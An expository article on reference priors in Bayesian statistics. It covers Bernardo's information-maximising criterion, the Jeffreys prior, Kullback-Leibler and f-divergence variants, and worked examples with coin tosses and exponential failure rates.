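# Reference priors in Bayesian inference

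## What a reference prior is for

Bayesian inference uses probability to describe uncertainty about unknown quantities. An analysis starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown quantity before the data are used, and ends with a posterior, the distribution afterwards. Earlier studies or expert judgement sometimes provide a good prior. Often they do not, or the people who will read the result disagree about it, and the analyst then wants a prior that lets the data determine the posterior as far as possible. A reference prior is one way to do this. It is derived from the statistical model by a mathematical rule that selects the prior under which the data is expected to add the most information about the quantity of interest. The Spanish statistician José Bernardo proposed the method in 1979.

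Priors of this kind have many names, including vague, default, objective and noninformative. Consonni, Fouskakis and colleagues warn in *Prior Distributions for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (2018) that some of these names are misleading. "Reference prior" is a narrower term for a prior produced by Bernardo's rule.

### Bayes' theorem and its vocabulary

Let $\theta$ stand for an unknown parameter and $x$ for the data. A statistical model gives a probability $p(x\mid\theta)$ to every possible data set for every value of $\theta$. Once the data are in, $x$ stays fixed and the same expression becomes a function of $\theta$, called the likelihood. With a prior $\pi(\theta)$, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior as

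$$\pi(\theta\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)}{\int p(x\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta}.$$

The posterior is the prior times the likelihood at each value of $\theta$, divided by the total so that it integrates to one. Suppose a treatment works for 5 of 30 patients and $\theta$ is its long-run success rate. The likelihood is proportional to $\theta^{5}(1-\theta)^{25}$. With a constant prior between 0 and 1, the posterior has the same shape, and its mean is $6/32$, or about 0.188.

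A constant prior on the interval from 0 to 1 has total mass one, so it is proper. A constant prior on the whole real line has infinite mass, so it is improper, and strictly speaking Bayes' theorem does not apply to it. Statisticians put improper priors into the formula anyway. For the mean of a normal distribution with known standard deviation $\sigma$, a constant prior and $n$ observations give a proper posterior, which is normal, centred on the sample average, with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Using an improper prior is harmless only when the integral in the denominator of the formula is finite. Bernardo (1997), in *Non-informative priors do not exist*, a published dialogue with two colleagues, treats improper priors as a by-product of convenient mathematics. He argues that a real physical quantity lies below some bound $c$, so a uniform prior from 0 to $c$ would be proper, but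 people want to avoid arguing about the value of $c$.

Most models contain more than one unknown. Someone who measures a length repeatedly wants the true length, which is the quantity of interest. The spread of the instrument's errors is also unknown, and the model cannot do without it; it is a nuisance parameter. If $\theta$ is the quantity of interest and $\lambda$ the nuisance parameter, the analyst needs a joint prior $\pi(\theta,\lambda)$ and gets the posterior for $\theta$ by averaging over $\lambda$:

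$$\pi(\theta\mid x)\;\propto\;\int p(x\mid\theta,\lambda)\,\pi(\theta,\lambda)\,d\lambda .$$

Nuisance parameters are a large part of the practical case for having a rule for choosing priors. Bernardo (2005) concedes in *Reference Analysis* that, in theory, a scientist should use the available knowledge to work out a joint prior for all the unknowns. But this is very difficult in a realistic model with many nuisance parameters, few of which have a simple interpretation, and it is harder still if a scientific community has to agree on the result.

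### Why a flat prior is not neutral

The probabilities given by a flat prior, one that is constant in the chosen parameter, depend on which parameter is chosen, even though a flat prior is the obvious way to express having no opinion. Suppose the side $s$ of a square lies between 0 and 2. A flat prior on the side has density $1/2$, so it gives probability $1/2$ to the side being below 1. The area $a=s^2$ of the same square lies between 0 and 4. A flat prior on the area has density $1/4$, so it gives probability $1/4$ to the area being below 1. The area is below 1 exactly when the side is, so the two priors give probabilities for the same event that differ by a factor of two.

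When we change variables from $\theta$ to $\phi$, we must multiply the density by $|d\theta/d\phi|$ so that every event keeps its probability. A flat prior on the area of a square becomes $s/2$ as a prior on the side $s$, which increases with $s$ and so favours large squares. A flat prior stays flat only under a linear change of scale, so using one always involves a choice of scale.

The choice of prior may matter little with a fair amount of data. In the example of 5 successes in 30, switching from a prior flat in $\theta$ to one flat in $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\theta}$ moves the posterior mean from 0.188 to 0.177. Berger, Bernardo and Sun work through this case in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*. They call the gap negligible in practice, since the posterior standard error is about 0.07, but still find it unappealing that the answer depends on a rather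 arbitrary choice.

Flat priors are less benign when there are many parameters. Suppose a model has ten unknown means and the quantity of interest is the sum of their squares, $\phi$. A flat prior on each mean implies a density for $\phi$ proportional to $\phi^4$, because the volume of a ten-dimensional ball grows with the tenth power of its radius. Doubling $\phi$ therefore makes the density sixteen times as large. Bernardo uses this example, which goes back to Charles Stein in 1959, to show that flat priors can be very informative. He adds that replacing the flat prior with a proper one, a very wide normal distribution, does not fix the bad posterior. In *Reference priors for high energy physics*, Demortier, Jain and Prosper (2010) describe uniform priors as common in particle physics, with posteriors that vary with the parametrisation and can even be improper.

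### Fisher information, the Jeffreys prior and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist, looked for a rule that would give the same answer on every scale. His rule rests on the Fisher information, the expected curvature of the log likelihood:

$$I(\theta)=-\,\mathrm{E}_{x\mid\theta}\!\left[\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta^2}\log p(x\mid\theta)\right].$$

The more sharply the log likelihood curves around its peak, the more precisely one observation locates the parameter, because nearby values of $\theta$ then fit the data worse. Fisher information is the expected value of this curvature. For a single trial with success rate $\theta$ it is $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$, which is 4 at $\theta=0.5$ and about 101 at $\theta=0.01$. For the same number of trials, the standard error is therefore about $\sqrt{101/4}\approx 5$ times smaller for a rate near 0.01 than for a rate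 near one half.

The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of this quantity, or, when there are several parameters, to the square root of the determinant of the corresponding matrix:

$$\pi(\theta)\;\propto\;\sqrt{I(\theta)}.$$

The Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, is invariant under a change of parameter. If $\theta$ is rewritten as $\phi$, the chain rule multiplies the Fisher information by $(d\theta/d\phi)^2$, so its square root is multiplied by $|d\theta/d\phi|$. A probability density changes by the same factor. Two analysts who apply the rule to different parameterizations therefore get the same probabilities for the same events.

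For the success rate, the rule gives the prior $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$, which is flat in $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\theta}$. The Fisher information is constant on this arcsine scale. So with one parameter, the Jeffreys prior can be read as a flat prior on the scale where a given amount of data is equally informative at every value. Sun, Berger and Bernardo (2010), in the lecture *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors*, credit Egon Pearson with recommending this prior for the success rate as early as 1925.

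The third tool measures how far one distribution lies from another. For a density $p$ and an alternative $q$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $q$ from $p$ is

$$\kappa\{q\mid p\}=\int p(\theta)\,\log\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}\,d\theta ,$$

the expected log ratio of the two densities when $p$ is the true one. It is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise, it does not depend on the scale of $\theta$, and it is not symmetric. Take a fair coin as $p$ and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten as $q$: the divergence is 0.51. Exchange the two and it is 0.37.

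With the posterior as $p$ and the prior as $q$, the divergence measures how much the data have changed the analyst's distribution. Suppose the analyst in the square example learns for certain that the side is below 1. Under the flat prior on the side, the posterior density is twice the prior density wherever the posterior is not zero, so the divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Under the flat prior on the area, the ratio is four and the divergence is $\log 4$, about 1.39, which is twice as large. How much there is to learn thus depends on the prior as well as the data. *An Introduction to Bayesian Reference Analysis*, by Bernardo and Ramón, builds its exposition on the fact that the more an analyst knows beforehand, the less an experiment can be expected to add.

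### From Laplace to the formal definition

Thomas Bayes used a flat prior for a success rate in an essay published in 1763, after his death. Pierre-Simon Laplace made the flat prior into a general method, which he set out at length in 1812. According to Berger and colleagues, he held that one should first choose a scale on which the parameter's values are equally likely before applying it. The method became known as "inverse probability" and dominated statistical practice until the 1920s, when objections to the universal flat prior had become widely known. Most statisticians also did not want personal opinions in scientific work, so R. A. Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and others built methods that used no prior.

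Jeffreys (1946), in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, proposed an alternative to the flat prior. He showed that a certain differential form stays the same under all transformations of the parameters, and offered it as a general rule for choosing priors in a large class of problems. Two referees reviewed the paper for the Royal Society. Aitken (1945), in *Referee's report by Alexander Craig Aitken*, recommended publication but said that the author's point was remote from his own. Whittaker (1945), in *Referee's report by Edmund Taylor Whittaker*, was not greatly impressed and admitted that he did not know the subject well enough. Jeffreys later recognized that the rule is reliable only for models with one continuous parameter, and he modified it case by case for models with more.

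Reference priors also draw on communication theory. In 1956 the British statistician Dennis Lindley used Claude Shannon's work on information to derive a measure of how much information an experiment provides, given the experimenter's prior knowledge. He wanted to compare experiments and design good ones. Bernardo, who wrote a doctoral thesis on experimental design under Lindley in the 1970s, instead held the experiment fixed and looked for the prior that left the most information for it to provide. He was also motivated by paradoxes that Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek had published in 1972 and 1973, which showed that no single prior could serve for every question about a model with several parameters. Bernardo's *Reference Posterior Distributions for Bayesian Inference* (1979) presented a procedure for describing what the data imply without adding any other information.

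That first version was largely informal. Between 1989 and 1992, Bernardo and the American statistician James Berger worked out how to treat several parameters one after another, and gave precise definitions for models whose posteriors become normal as data accumulate. *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) gave a rigorous general definition for one continuous parameter, with a condition for when an improper prior is legitimate and an explicit formula that does not require the posterior to become normal. Berger, Bernardo and Sun's book *Objective Bayesian Inference* (2024), written partly for readers with no Bayesian training, recommends the reference prior.

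### A standard for reporting, relative to a model

Bernardo proposes reference priors as consensus functions, to be used "as standards for scientific communication", and not as approximations to anybody's personal beliefs. He borrows a comparison from George Box and George Tiao. A court picks jurors with no connection to the case so that the testimony will outweigh the ideas they brought with them, and a scientist picks a reference prior for the same reason. On this view, even a scientist with strong opinions will persuade colleagues better with an analysis that the data dominate. The scientist can also compute a second posterior from those opinions and compare it with the reference posterior. The distance between the two shows how much of the conclusion comes from the opinions. The method takes its name from this comparison.

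Bernardo holds that any prior reflects some form of knowledge, and he does not claim that a reference prior describes ignorance. He would not systematically bet according to a reference posterior, since his own beliefs may be quite different. He reads that posterior as the answer to a "what if" question about what one could conclude if prior knowledge were such that the data dominated. Berger, Bernardo and Sun are similarly modest about the word "objective". In their chapter on frequentism, Berger and colleagues write that "there is no unambiguous objectivity", and that the best one can do is find priors that have minimal information in some sense and good properties, and then agree as a profession to use them. When Bernardo calls the analysis objective, he means only that it depends on nothing beyond the model and the data, and he grants that choosing the model is partly subjective.

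A reference prior therefore has the least influence only relative to a model. In the example of the square, flatness alone doesn't determine whether the prior should be flat in the side or in the area, but the model does. If somebody measures the side with a ruler whose errors have the same spread at every length, the Fisher information is constant in the side. The Jeffreys prior is then flat in the side, and the probability of a side below 1 is $1/2$, whichever scale the analyst works on. If the square is cut from sheet metal and somebody weighs it on a balance whose errors have the same spread at every weight, the measurement bears on the area, so the prior is flat in the area and the probability is $1/4$.

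A reference prior also depends on the design of the experiment. A researcher who fixes 30 trials in advance and sees 5 successes gets the prior $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$ and a posterior mean of 0.177. A researcher who continues until the fifth success, and reaches it on trial 30, has a different model, for which Bernardo gives $\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$ as the usual recommendation. The posterior mean is then 0.164, although the two likelihoods are proportional. Subjective Bayesians, for whom a prior states what a person believes, object that nobody's belief about a success rate should depend on when the trials stop. Bernardo accepts the dependence because he sees the prior as part of a "what if" question that changes with the experiment.

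## The quantity a reference prior maximises

Bernardo wanted the prior under which an experiment adds the most information, so he needed a way to measure that information. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between prior and posterior measures how far one data set shifts the analyst's beliefs. Because the analyst has to choose the prior before seeing any data, Lindley's measure averages this divergence over all the data sets the experiment could produce.

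### Expected information from one experiment

Let $M$ be the model and $p(\theta)$ a candidate prior. Together they give each data set $x$ the probability $p(x)=\int p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$. The expected information is

$$I\{p\mid M\}=\int p(x)\left[\int p(\theta\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(\theta\mid x)}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta\right]dx .$$

The inner integral is the gain from one data set, and the outer integral averages these gains, weighting each by the probability of its data set. If the distribution of the data does not depend on $\theta$, every posterior equals the prior and the expected information is zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question gives $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats, when both answers are equally likely. This is one bit.

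We can also average in the other order. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of posterior to prior equals $p(x\mid\theta)/p(x)$, so

$$I\{p\mid M\}=\int p(\theta)\,g(\theta)\,d\theta,\qquad g(\theta)=\int p(x\mid\theta)\,\log\frac{p(x\mid\theta)}{p(x)}\,dx .$$

Here $g(\theta)$ is the average gain when $\theta$ is the true value. It shows which parameter values an experiment can reveal easily, and leads to the formula for the reference prior.

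Communication engineers call the same quantity mutual information. For them, $\theta$ is a message sent through a noisy channel, $x$ is the signal received, and the prior describes how often the sender uses each message. The capacity of the channel is the largest expected information over all priors. *A scaling law from discrete to continuous solutions of channel capacity problems* (2017) treats the choice of a prior in these terms. However, a sender can choose to use only messages that the receiver can tell apart despite the noise, whereas a scientist can't control the true value of a parameter.

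### One toss of a coin

A coin lands heads with unknown probability $\theta$. If the prior on $\theta$ is symmetric about $1/2$, heads and tails each have probability $1/2$ before a single toss. Observing heads then multiplies the prior density by $2\theta$, and observing tails multiplies it by $2(1-\theta)$.

Under the flat prior, the posterior density after a head is $2\theta$, and the gain is

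$$\int_0^1 2\theta\,\log(2\theta)\,d\theta=\log 2-\tfrac12\approx 0.193 .$$

A tail gives the same gain, so the expected information is 0.193 nats. The Jeffreys prior $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$, scaled to total mass one, is the beta distribution with both parameters equal to $1/2$, written Beta(1/2, 1/2). Its expected information is $1-\log 2$, or 0.307 nats. A prior with half its mass on $\theta=0$ and half on $\theta=1$ describes a coin that either always lands tails or always lands heads. One toss shows which, so the expected information is $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats. This is the most any prior can give, because a toss has only two outcomes.

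The function $g(\theta)$ explains this ranking. For any symmetric prior, it equals $\log 2+\theta\log\theta+(1-\theta)\log(1-\theta)$, which is zero at $\theta=0.5$, 0.368 at $\theta=0.9$ and 0.693 at $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1$. Such a prior therefore scores higher when more of its mass is near 0 and 1.

The maximising prior is useless for inference. After a single head, the analyst would be certain that the coin can never land tails. If the next toss is a tail, Bayes' theorem gives zero divided by zero. Restricting the choice to smooth, positive densities doesn't help. The beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.01 is smooth and positive between 0 and 1, and it scores 0.677, but one head moves its mean from 0.5 to 0.99. Smooth priors can score as close to 0.693 as we like by putting more of their mass near 0 and 1, but they never reach it, so there is no best one.

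According to *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (2017), the best prior for the coin consists of isolated points for any finite number of tosses, and these points merge into the Jeffreys prior only as the number of tosses goes to infinity.

### Repeating the experiment without end

Bernardo's solution is to imagine $k$ independent repetitions of the whole experiment and let $k$ go to infinity. If the real experiment consists of 30 tosses, one repetition is another 30 tosses. The repetitions are used only to choose the prior, and the posterior uses only the real data. If $M^k$ is the model of $k$ repetitions, then as $k$ grows, $I\{p\mid M^k\}$ measures the missing information, which is the gap between what the prior contains and perfect knowledge of $\theta$. Bernardo stresses that the limit is part of the concept, not an approximation to a large finite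 sample.

Ten tosses already change the ranking of the three priors. The table gives the expected information in nats.

| Prior for the coin | One toss | Ten tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.193 | 0.854 |
| Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.307 | 1.054 |
| Half the mass on 0, half on 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The expected information under the two-point prior stays at 0.693 however many times we toss, because the tosses can only reveal which of the two values is true. Similarly, if a parameter has finitely many possible values and each gives a different data distribution, endless repetition identifies the true value, so the missing information equals the entropy of the prior, $-\sum_j p(\theta_j)\log p(\theta_j)$. Entropy is largest when all values are equally likely, so the reference prior is uniform for any such model.

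For a continuous parameter the missing information is infinite, because specifying a real number exactly takes an infinite amount of information. In a smooth model with one parameter, quadrupling the number of repetitions $k$ halves the standard error, which gives one more binary digit of $\theta$, or $\log 2$ nats. The expected information therefore grows like $\tfrac12\log k$ for every prior with a positive continuous density, so maximising its infinite limit can't distinguish between these priors. If the parameter range is unbounded, the prior may also be improper, and the data then have no proper probability distribution over which to average the information.

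### The definition of 2009

Berger and colleagues avoid both difficulties by comparing priors two at a time on bounded ranges. Take a closed, bounded range $\Theta_0$ inside the parameter space, such as success rates from 0.01 to 0.99. Cut the proposed prior $\pi$ and a rival $p$ to this range and rescale each to total mass one, which gives the proper priors $\pi_0$ and $p_0$. The proposed prior maximises the missing information if, for every such range and every rival,

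$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\Big\{I\{\pi_0\mid M^k\}-I\{p_0\mid M^k\}\Big\}\;\ge\;0 .$$

Both terms go to infinity, but their difference need not. In smooth models with one parameter, for large $k$,

$$I\{p\mid M^k\}\;\approx\;\tfrac12\log k + C-\kappa\{\pi_J\mid p\},$$

where $\pi_J$ is the Jeffreys prior scaled to total mass one on the range and the constant $C$ is the same for all priors. The growing term cancels when we subtract, and what remains is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. In the example of the coin, the lead of Beta(1/2, 1/2) over the flat prior is 0.114 nats after one toss and 0.200 after ten, and it tends to 0.145. So the Jeffreys prior wins by a small but lasting margin.

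The definition also needs a class of candidate priors. Berger and colleagues usually admit all positive, continuous functions that give proper posteriors, which excludes the two-point prior. If a scientific community agrees on some fact about $\theta$, it can narrow the class to priors consistent with that fact, and the reference prior is then the best one in the narrower class.

A reference prior must maximise the missing information in this sense and must also be permissible, a condition that guards against improper priors whose posteriors poorly approximate those from proper priors. Berger and colleagues consider maximising the missing information considerably more important than permissibility. Permissibility also involves a choice of bounded ranges. They suspected in 2009 that this choice makes no difference, but Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026) give counterexamples in *Inconsistency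 between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*.

### From the definition to a formula

The definition lets us check a proposed prior, but it doesn't tell us how to find one. For that we return to the average gain at each parameter value. Let $t_k$ stand for the data from $k$ repetitions, or for any summary that preserves the likelihood, and let

$$g_k(\theta)=\int p(t_k\mid\theta)\,\log\frac{p(\theta\mid t_k)}{p(\theta)}\,dt_k .$$

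The expected information is the average of $g_k(\theta)$ under the prior. Suppose that $g_k$ is larger at one value than at another. Moving a little prior mass from the low value to the high one then raises the expected information. (The move also changes the posteriors, but to first order that effect cancels.) So a positive density can be the best prior only if $g_k(\theta)$ is the same at every $\theta$. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for the prior gives

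$$p(\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\left\{\int p(t_k\mid\theta)\,\log p(\theta\mid t_k)\,dt_k\right\}.$$

Bernardo reaches the same equation by rewriting the expected information as a constant minus a Kullback-Leibler divergence. The prior appears on both sides of the equation, because the posterior on the right depends on it. For small $k$ the equation may have no smooth solution. With one toss of the coin, for instance, the gain is zero in the middle and 0.693 at the ends, and no smooth prior can make it equal everywhere.

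Large $k$ removes the circularity. Replace the unknown prior on the right by any convenient positive function $\pi^*(\theta)$, and compare the two posterior densities at the same point:

$$\frac{p(\theta\mid t_k)}{\pi^*(\theta\mid t_k)}=\frac{p(\theta)}{\pi^*(\theta)}\cdot\frac{\int p(t_k\mid\tau)\,\pi^*(\tau)\,d\tau}{\int p(t_k\mid\tau)\,p(\tau)\,d\tau}.$$

The formula always evaluates the posterior at the value of $\theta$ that generated the data. As $k$ grows, the likelihood concentrates around that value, so each integral depends on its prior only there, and the second factor tends to $\pi^*(\theta)/p(\theta)$. This cancels the first factor, the ratio tends to one, and the choice of $\pi^*$ drops out. The explicit formula of Berger and colleagues follows:

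$$f_k(\theta)=\exp\left\{\int p(t_k\mid\theta)\,\log \pi^*(\theta\mid t_k)\,dt_k\right\},\qquad \pi(\theta)=\lim_{k\to\infty}\frac{f_k(\theta)}{f_k(\theta_0)} .$$

Here $\theta_0$ is any fixed interior point of the parameter range. We divide by $f_k(\theta_0)$ because $f_k$ grows without limit. The division doesn't change the posterior, because a constant factor in the prior cancels in Bayes' theorem.

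The coin example shows how the starting prior loses its influence. The table shows the density the formula gives to $\theta=0.1$ divided by the density it gives to $\theta=0.5$.

| Starting prior $\pi^*$ | $k=1$ | $k=10$ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.44 | 1.82 | 1.67 |
| Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 2.41 | 1.79 | 1.67 |

After one toss, the two starting priors give very different answers. After ten, they nearly agree, but both are still some way from the limit, which is the ratio under the Jeffreys prior.

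The theorem behind the formula requires the expected information to be finite on bounded ranges. The posterior from $\pi^*$ must be proper and must concentrate on the true value as $k$ grows. The ratio $f_k(\theta)/f_k(\theta_0)$ must be regular enough for the limit to pass through an integral, and the resulting prior must be permissible. The conditions don't require the posterior to become normal, so the formula covers models to which the Jeffreys rule does not apply. The formula also doesn't involve any bounded range. When the integral is intractable, simulation can estimate $f_k$ at a moderate $k$.

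### What follows from the criterion

Reference priors are consistent under reparameterisation. If we rewrite $\theta$ as $\phi$, the prior and posterior densities are both multiplied by $|d\theta/d\phi|$, which cancels in their ratio. Every candidate prior therefore has the same expected information on both scales, so the prior that maximises it for $\theta$ also maximises it for $\phi$ after the usual change of variables. Bernardo extends the result to piecewise one-to-one transformations, so the reference posterior for $\mu^2$ can be obtained from the one for a mean $\mu$ by ordinary probability calculus.

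A reference prior is also the same whether it is derived from the full data or from a sufficient statistic, which is a statistic that keeps all the information in the data about $\theta$. For a series of coin tosses, the number of heads is sufficient. The posterior given the number of heads is the same as the posterior given the full sequence, so the expected information and the reference prior are the same too. Using a sufficient statistic often makes the derivation much shorter, because a single number can replace a long vector.

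If the data are $n$ independent observations from one distribution, the reference prior does not depend on $n$, because $k$ repetitions of an experiment with $n$ observations are $nk$ observations, and the limit as $k$ goes to infinity is the same whether $n$ is 1 or 30. The analyst can therefore derive the prior for a single observation and use it for a sample of any size. Berger and colleagues, like Bernardo, instead justify this result by claiming that $nk$ observations carry exactly $n$ times the expected information of $k$ observations, which is incorrect. Under the flat prior, two tosses of the coin carry 0.330 nats, less than twice the 0.193 nats from one toss, because the information from the two tosses partly overlaps. The result still holds, since the argument from the limit does not use their claim.

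In a time series or a spatial model, where measurements are dependent, one record of 200 measurements is not equivalent to two independent records of 100, so the reference prior may change with the length of the record.

If the parameter is known to lie in a restricted range, its reference prior is the overall reference prior cut to that range, because the definition requires the comparison to hold on every bounded range. For example, if a success rate is known to lie between 0.1 and 0.5, the reference prior is proportional to $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$ there and zero elsewhere.

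### Replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence

The criterion uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but there are other measures of the distance between distributions. *Generalized Mutual Information and Their Reference Priors under Csizar f-Divergence* (Van Biesbroeck, 2023) examines how much depends on this choice. It starts from the second form of the expected information, the average of $g(\theta)$, which measures how far the distribution of the data for a known $\theta$ lies from the distribution of the data averaged over the prior. Engineers who study computer simulations use similar measures, based on many different divergences, to find out how strongly an output responds to one of the inputs. Van Biesbroeck allows the same freedom in choosing a prior, and the resulting quantity is the generalised mutual information.

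The main family replaces the logarithm by a function $f$ of the ratio $p(x)/p(x\mid\theta)$:

$$I_f\{p\mid M\}=\int p(\theta)\int f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{p(x\mid\theta)}\right)p(x\mid\theta)\,dx\,d\theta .$$

Choosing $f=-\log$ gives back the ordinary expected information. The $\alpha$-divergences, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, use

$$f_\alpha(u)=\frac{u^\alpha-\alpha u-(1-\alpha)}{\alpha(\alpha-1)},$$

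and they approach the Kullback-Leibler divergence as $\alpha$ goes to zero, as Van Biesbroeck (2024) notes in *Properly constrained reference priors decay rates for efficient and robust posterior inference*.

With an $\alpha$-divergence the information no longer grows without limit. In a smooth model, the ratio $u=p(x)/p(x\mid\theta)$ averages exactly one over the data that a given $\theta$ produces, so the information works out as one minus the average of $u^\alpha$, divided by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. As $k$ increases, $u$ goes to zero for typical data, the average of $u^\alpha$ goes to zero as well, and the information rises towards $1/[\alpha(1-\alpha)]$. All priors approach this same ceiling, so the definition has to magnify their differences by a factor that grows with $k$. For one parameter on a bounded range, the result is

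$$\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}-I_{f_\alpha}\{p\mid M^k\}\;\approx\;C_\alpha\,k^{-\alpha/2}\int p(\theta)\left[\frac{p(\theta)}{\sqrt{I(\theta)}}\right]^{\alpha}d\theta,$$

where $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information and $C_\alpha$ a positive constant. The best prior is the one with the smallest shortfall. By Jensen's inequality, the integral is smallest when the ratio in the brackets is constant, which means when $p(\theta)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$. The Jeffreys prior wins again.

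Van Biesbroeck proves that the Jeffreys prior is also optimal for a wider family, in which $f(u)$ behaves like $a\,u^\beta$ near zero, apart from an added constant. The result holds for $\beta$ between 0 and 1 with $a$ negative, and for $\beta$ between $-1$ and 0 with $a$ positive. The proofs need strong assumptions about the likelihood, which Van Biesbroeck acknowledges may be restrictive. For instance, the log likelihood must curve downwards everywhere, and its slope must rarely take extreme values. A normal model with known variance satisfies these assumptions.

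At $\beta=-1$, which corresponds to the chi-square distance, the result breaks down because the prior disappears from the leading term, and only a finer analysis can separate the priors. Van Biesbroeck leaves this case open and cites Clarke and Sun, who found the inverse of the Jeffreys prior to be the best in one setting. Malay Ghosh also obtains a prior other than Jeffreys' from a chi-square criterion, even without nuisance parameters. His prior is also invariant under a change of parameter, so invariance alone can't decide between it and the Jeffreys prior. Liu, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2014), in *On Divergence Measures Leading to Jeffreys and Other Reference Priors*, find further divergences that the Jeffreys prior maximises, along with new priors outside Bernardo's class. In smooth models, then, the Jeffreys prior's optimality doesn't require the logarithm, but it does depend on choosing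 a divergence from a broad family.

The generalised criterion is also convenient for restricting the candidate priors, because its limit is an explicit integral that a computer can maximise over any chosen class. Van Biesbroeck tries it on the coin with $\beta=1/2$, admitting only beta distributions with mean $2/3$. Two priors tie for the maximum. The uniqueness result does not apply here because it needs a class that contains averages of its members, and an average of two beta distributions is usually not a beta distribution. Van Biesbroeck suggests choosing the prior with the higher entropy. For models in which even the Jeffreys prior is hard to compute, *Variational inference for approximate objective priors using neural networks* (2025) uses the generalised mutual information as the objective of a numerical search.

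## Deriving the prior for one unknown parameter

The general formula for a reference prior works for almost any model with one continuous parameter, but it requires averaging over all possible data and then taking a limit. Most models have a shorter route to the same prior. The analyst identifies the type of model, derives the prior by the shortest valid route, and checks the result by repeating the derivation on another scale. The table gives the usual choices.

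| Type of model | How to recognise it | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The parameter shifts the data: density $f(x-\mu)$ | Symmetry gives a constant prior |
| Scale | The parameter stretches the data: density $f(x/\sigma)/\sigma$ | Symmetry gives $1/\sigma$ |
| Regular | The possible data are the same for every $\theta$, and the posterior becomes normal | Square root of the Fisher information |
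| Range depends on the parameter | Some data are impossible for some $\theta$ | Density of a good estimator at the true value, or the general formula |
| Finitely many values | The parameter can only be one of a list | Uniform prior |

Looking the model up first may make the derivation unnecessary. *A Catalog of Noninformative Priors* lists the Jeffreys prior, the reference prior and several alternatives for many standard models, and often notes whether the posterior is proper. Yang and Berger circulated it as an unfinished draft and asked readers to fill the gaps, so its entries are worth checking.

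### Why regular models lead to the Jeffreys prior

Take $k$ independent observations from a regular model. The best prior makes the expected gain $g_k(\theta)$, the average log ratio of posterior to prior density at the true value, the same at every $\theta$. For large $k$ the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{k\,I(\theta)}$, where $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information. Its log density at the true value is therefore

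$$\tfrac12\log\frac{k\,I(\theta)}{2\pi}-\tfrac12 z^2,$$

where $z$ is the distance between the estimate and the true value in standard errors. Over repeated data sets $z^2$ averages one, so

$$g_k(\theta)\;\approx\;\tfrac12\log\frac{k}{2\pi e}+\log\frac{\sqrt{I(\theta)}}{p(\theta)} .$$

The gain is the same everywhere only if $p(\theta)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$, which is the Jeffreys prior. Averaging the gain over the prior gives the large-$k$ expansion of the expected information from the previous section, now with its constant. On a bounded range, with $c=\int\sqrt{I(\theta)}\,d\theta$,

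$$I\{p\mid M^k\}\;\approx\;\tfrac12\log\frac{k}{2\pi e}+\log c-\kappa\{\pi_J\mid p\},$$

where $\pi_J$ is again the Jeffreys prior scaled to total mass one.

Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron gave the modern proof in 1994, under roughly the conditions that make the posterior normal in large samples. According to Clarke and Ghosal, Ibragimov and Hasminsky had already established the result in 1973, without using the term "reference prior". *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) derives a comparable expansion for dependent data whose distribution changes over time.

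The expansion is accurate only for large $k$. For ten tosses of a coin under the Jeffreys prior, it gives 0.88 nats, while the exact figure is 1.05. For a single toss it gives a negative number, although the expected information cannot be negative.

The same argument gives the reference prior without second derivatives. If the posterior becomes normal with standard deviation $s(\theta)/\sqrt{k}$, the reference prior is proportional to $1/s(\theta)$. Bernardo and Ramón state a more general version, which uses an estimator that converges to the true value and, in large samples, keeps all the information in the data. The prior is then the approximate posterior density given the estimate, with the estimate set equal to $\theta$, viewed as a function of $\theta$. An analyst who knows the large-sample standard error of such an estimator can often get the prior directly from it.

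### A failure rate

Suppose components fail at a constant rate $\theta$ per hour, so a lifetime $x$ has the exponential density $\theta e^{-\theta x}$. The log likelihood of one lifetime is $\log\theta-\theta x$, and its second derivative is $-1/\theta^2$ whatever the value of $x$. The Fisher information is therefore $1/\theta^2$ and the reference prior is

$$\pi(\theta)\;\propto\;\frac1\theta .$$

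This prior is improper, but one observed lifetime makes the posterior proper. After $n$ lifetimes with total $t$, the posterior is proportional to $\theta^{n-1}e^{-\theta t}$, a gamma distribution with mean $n/t$. If five components last 20 hours in total, the posterior mean is 0.25 failures per hour and the posterior standard deviation is 0.11.

We can check the result by starting again with the mean lifetime $\mu=1/\theta$. The log likelihood is now $-\log\mu-x/\mu$. Since $x$ has mean $\mu$, the Fisher information is $1/\mu^2$ and the prior is $1/\mu$. Converting the first prior, $1/\theta$, to $\mu$ gives the same result, because $1/\theta=\mu$ times $|d\theta/d\mu|=1/\mu^2$ is $1/\mu$.

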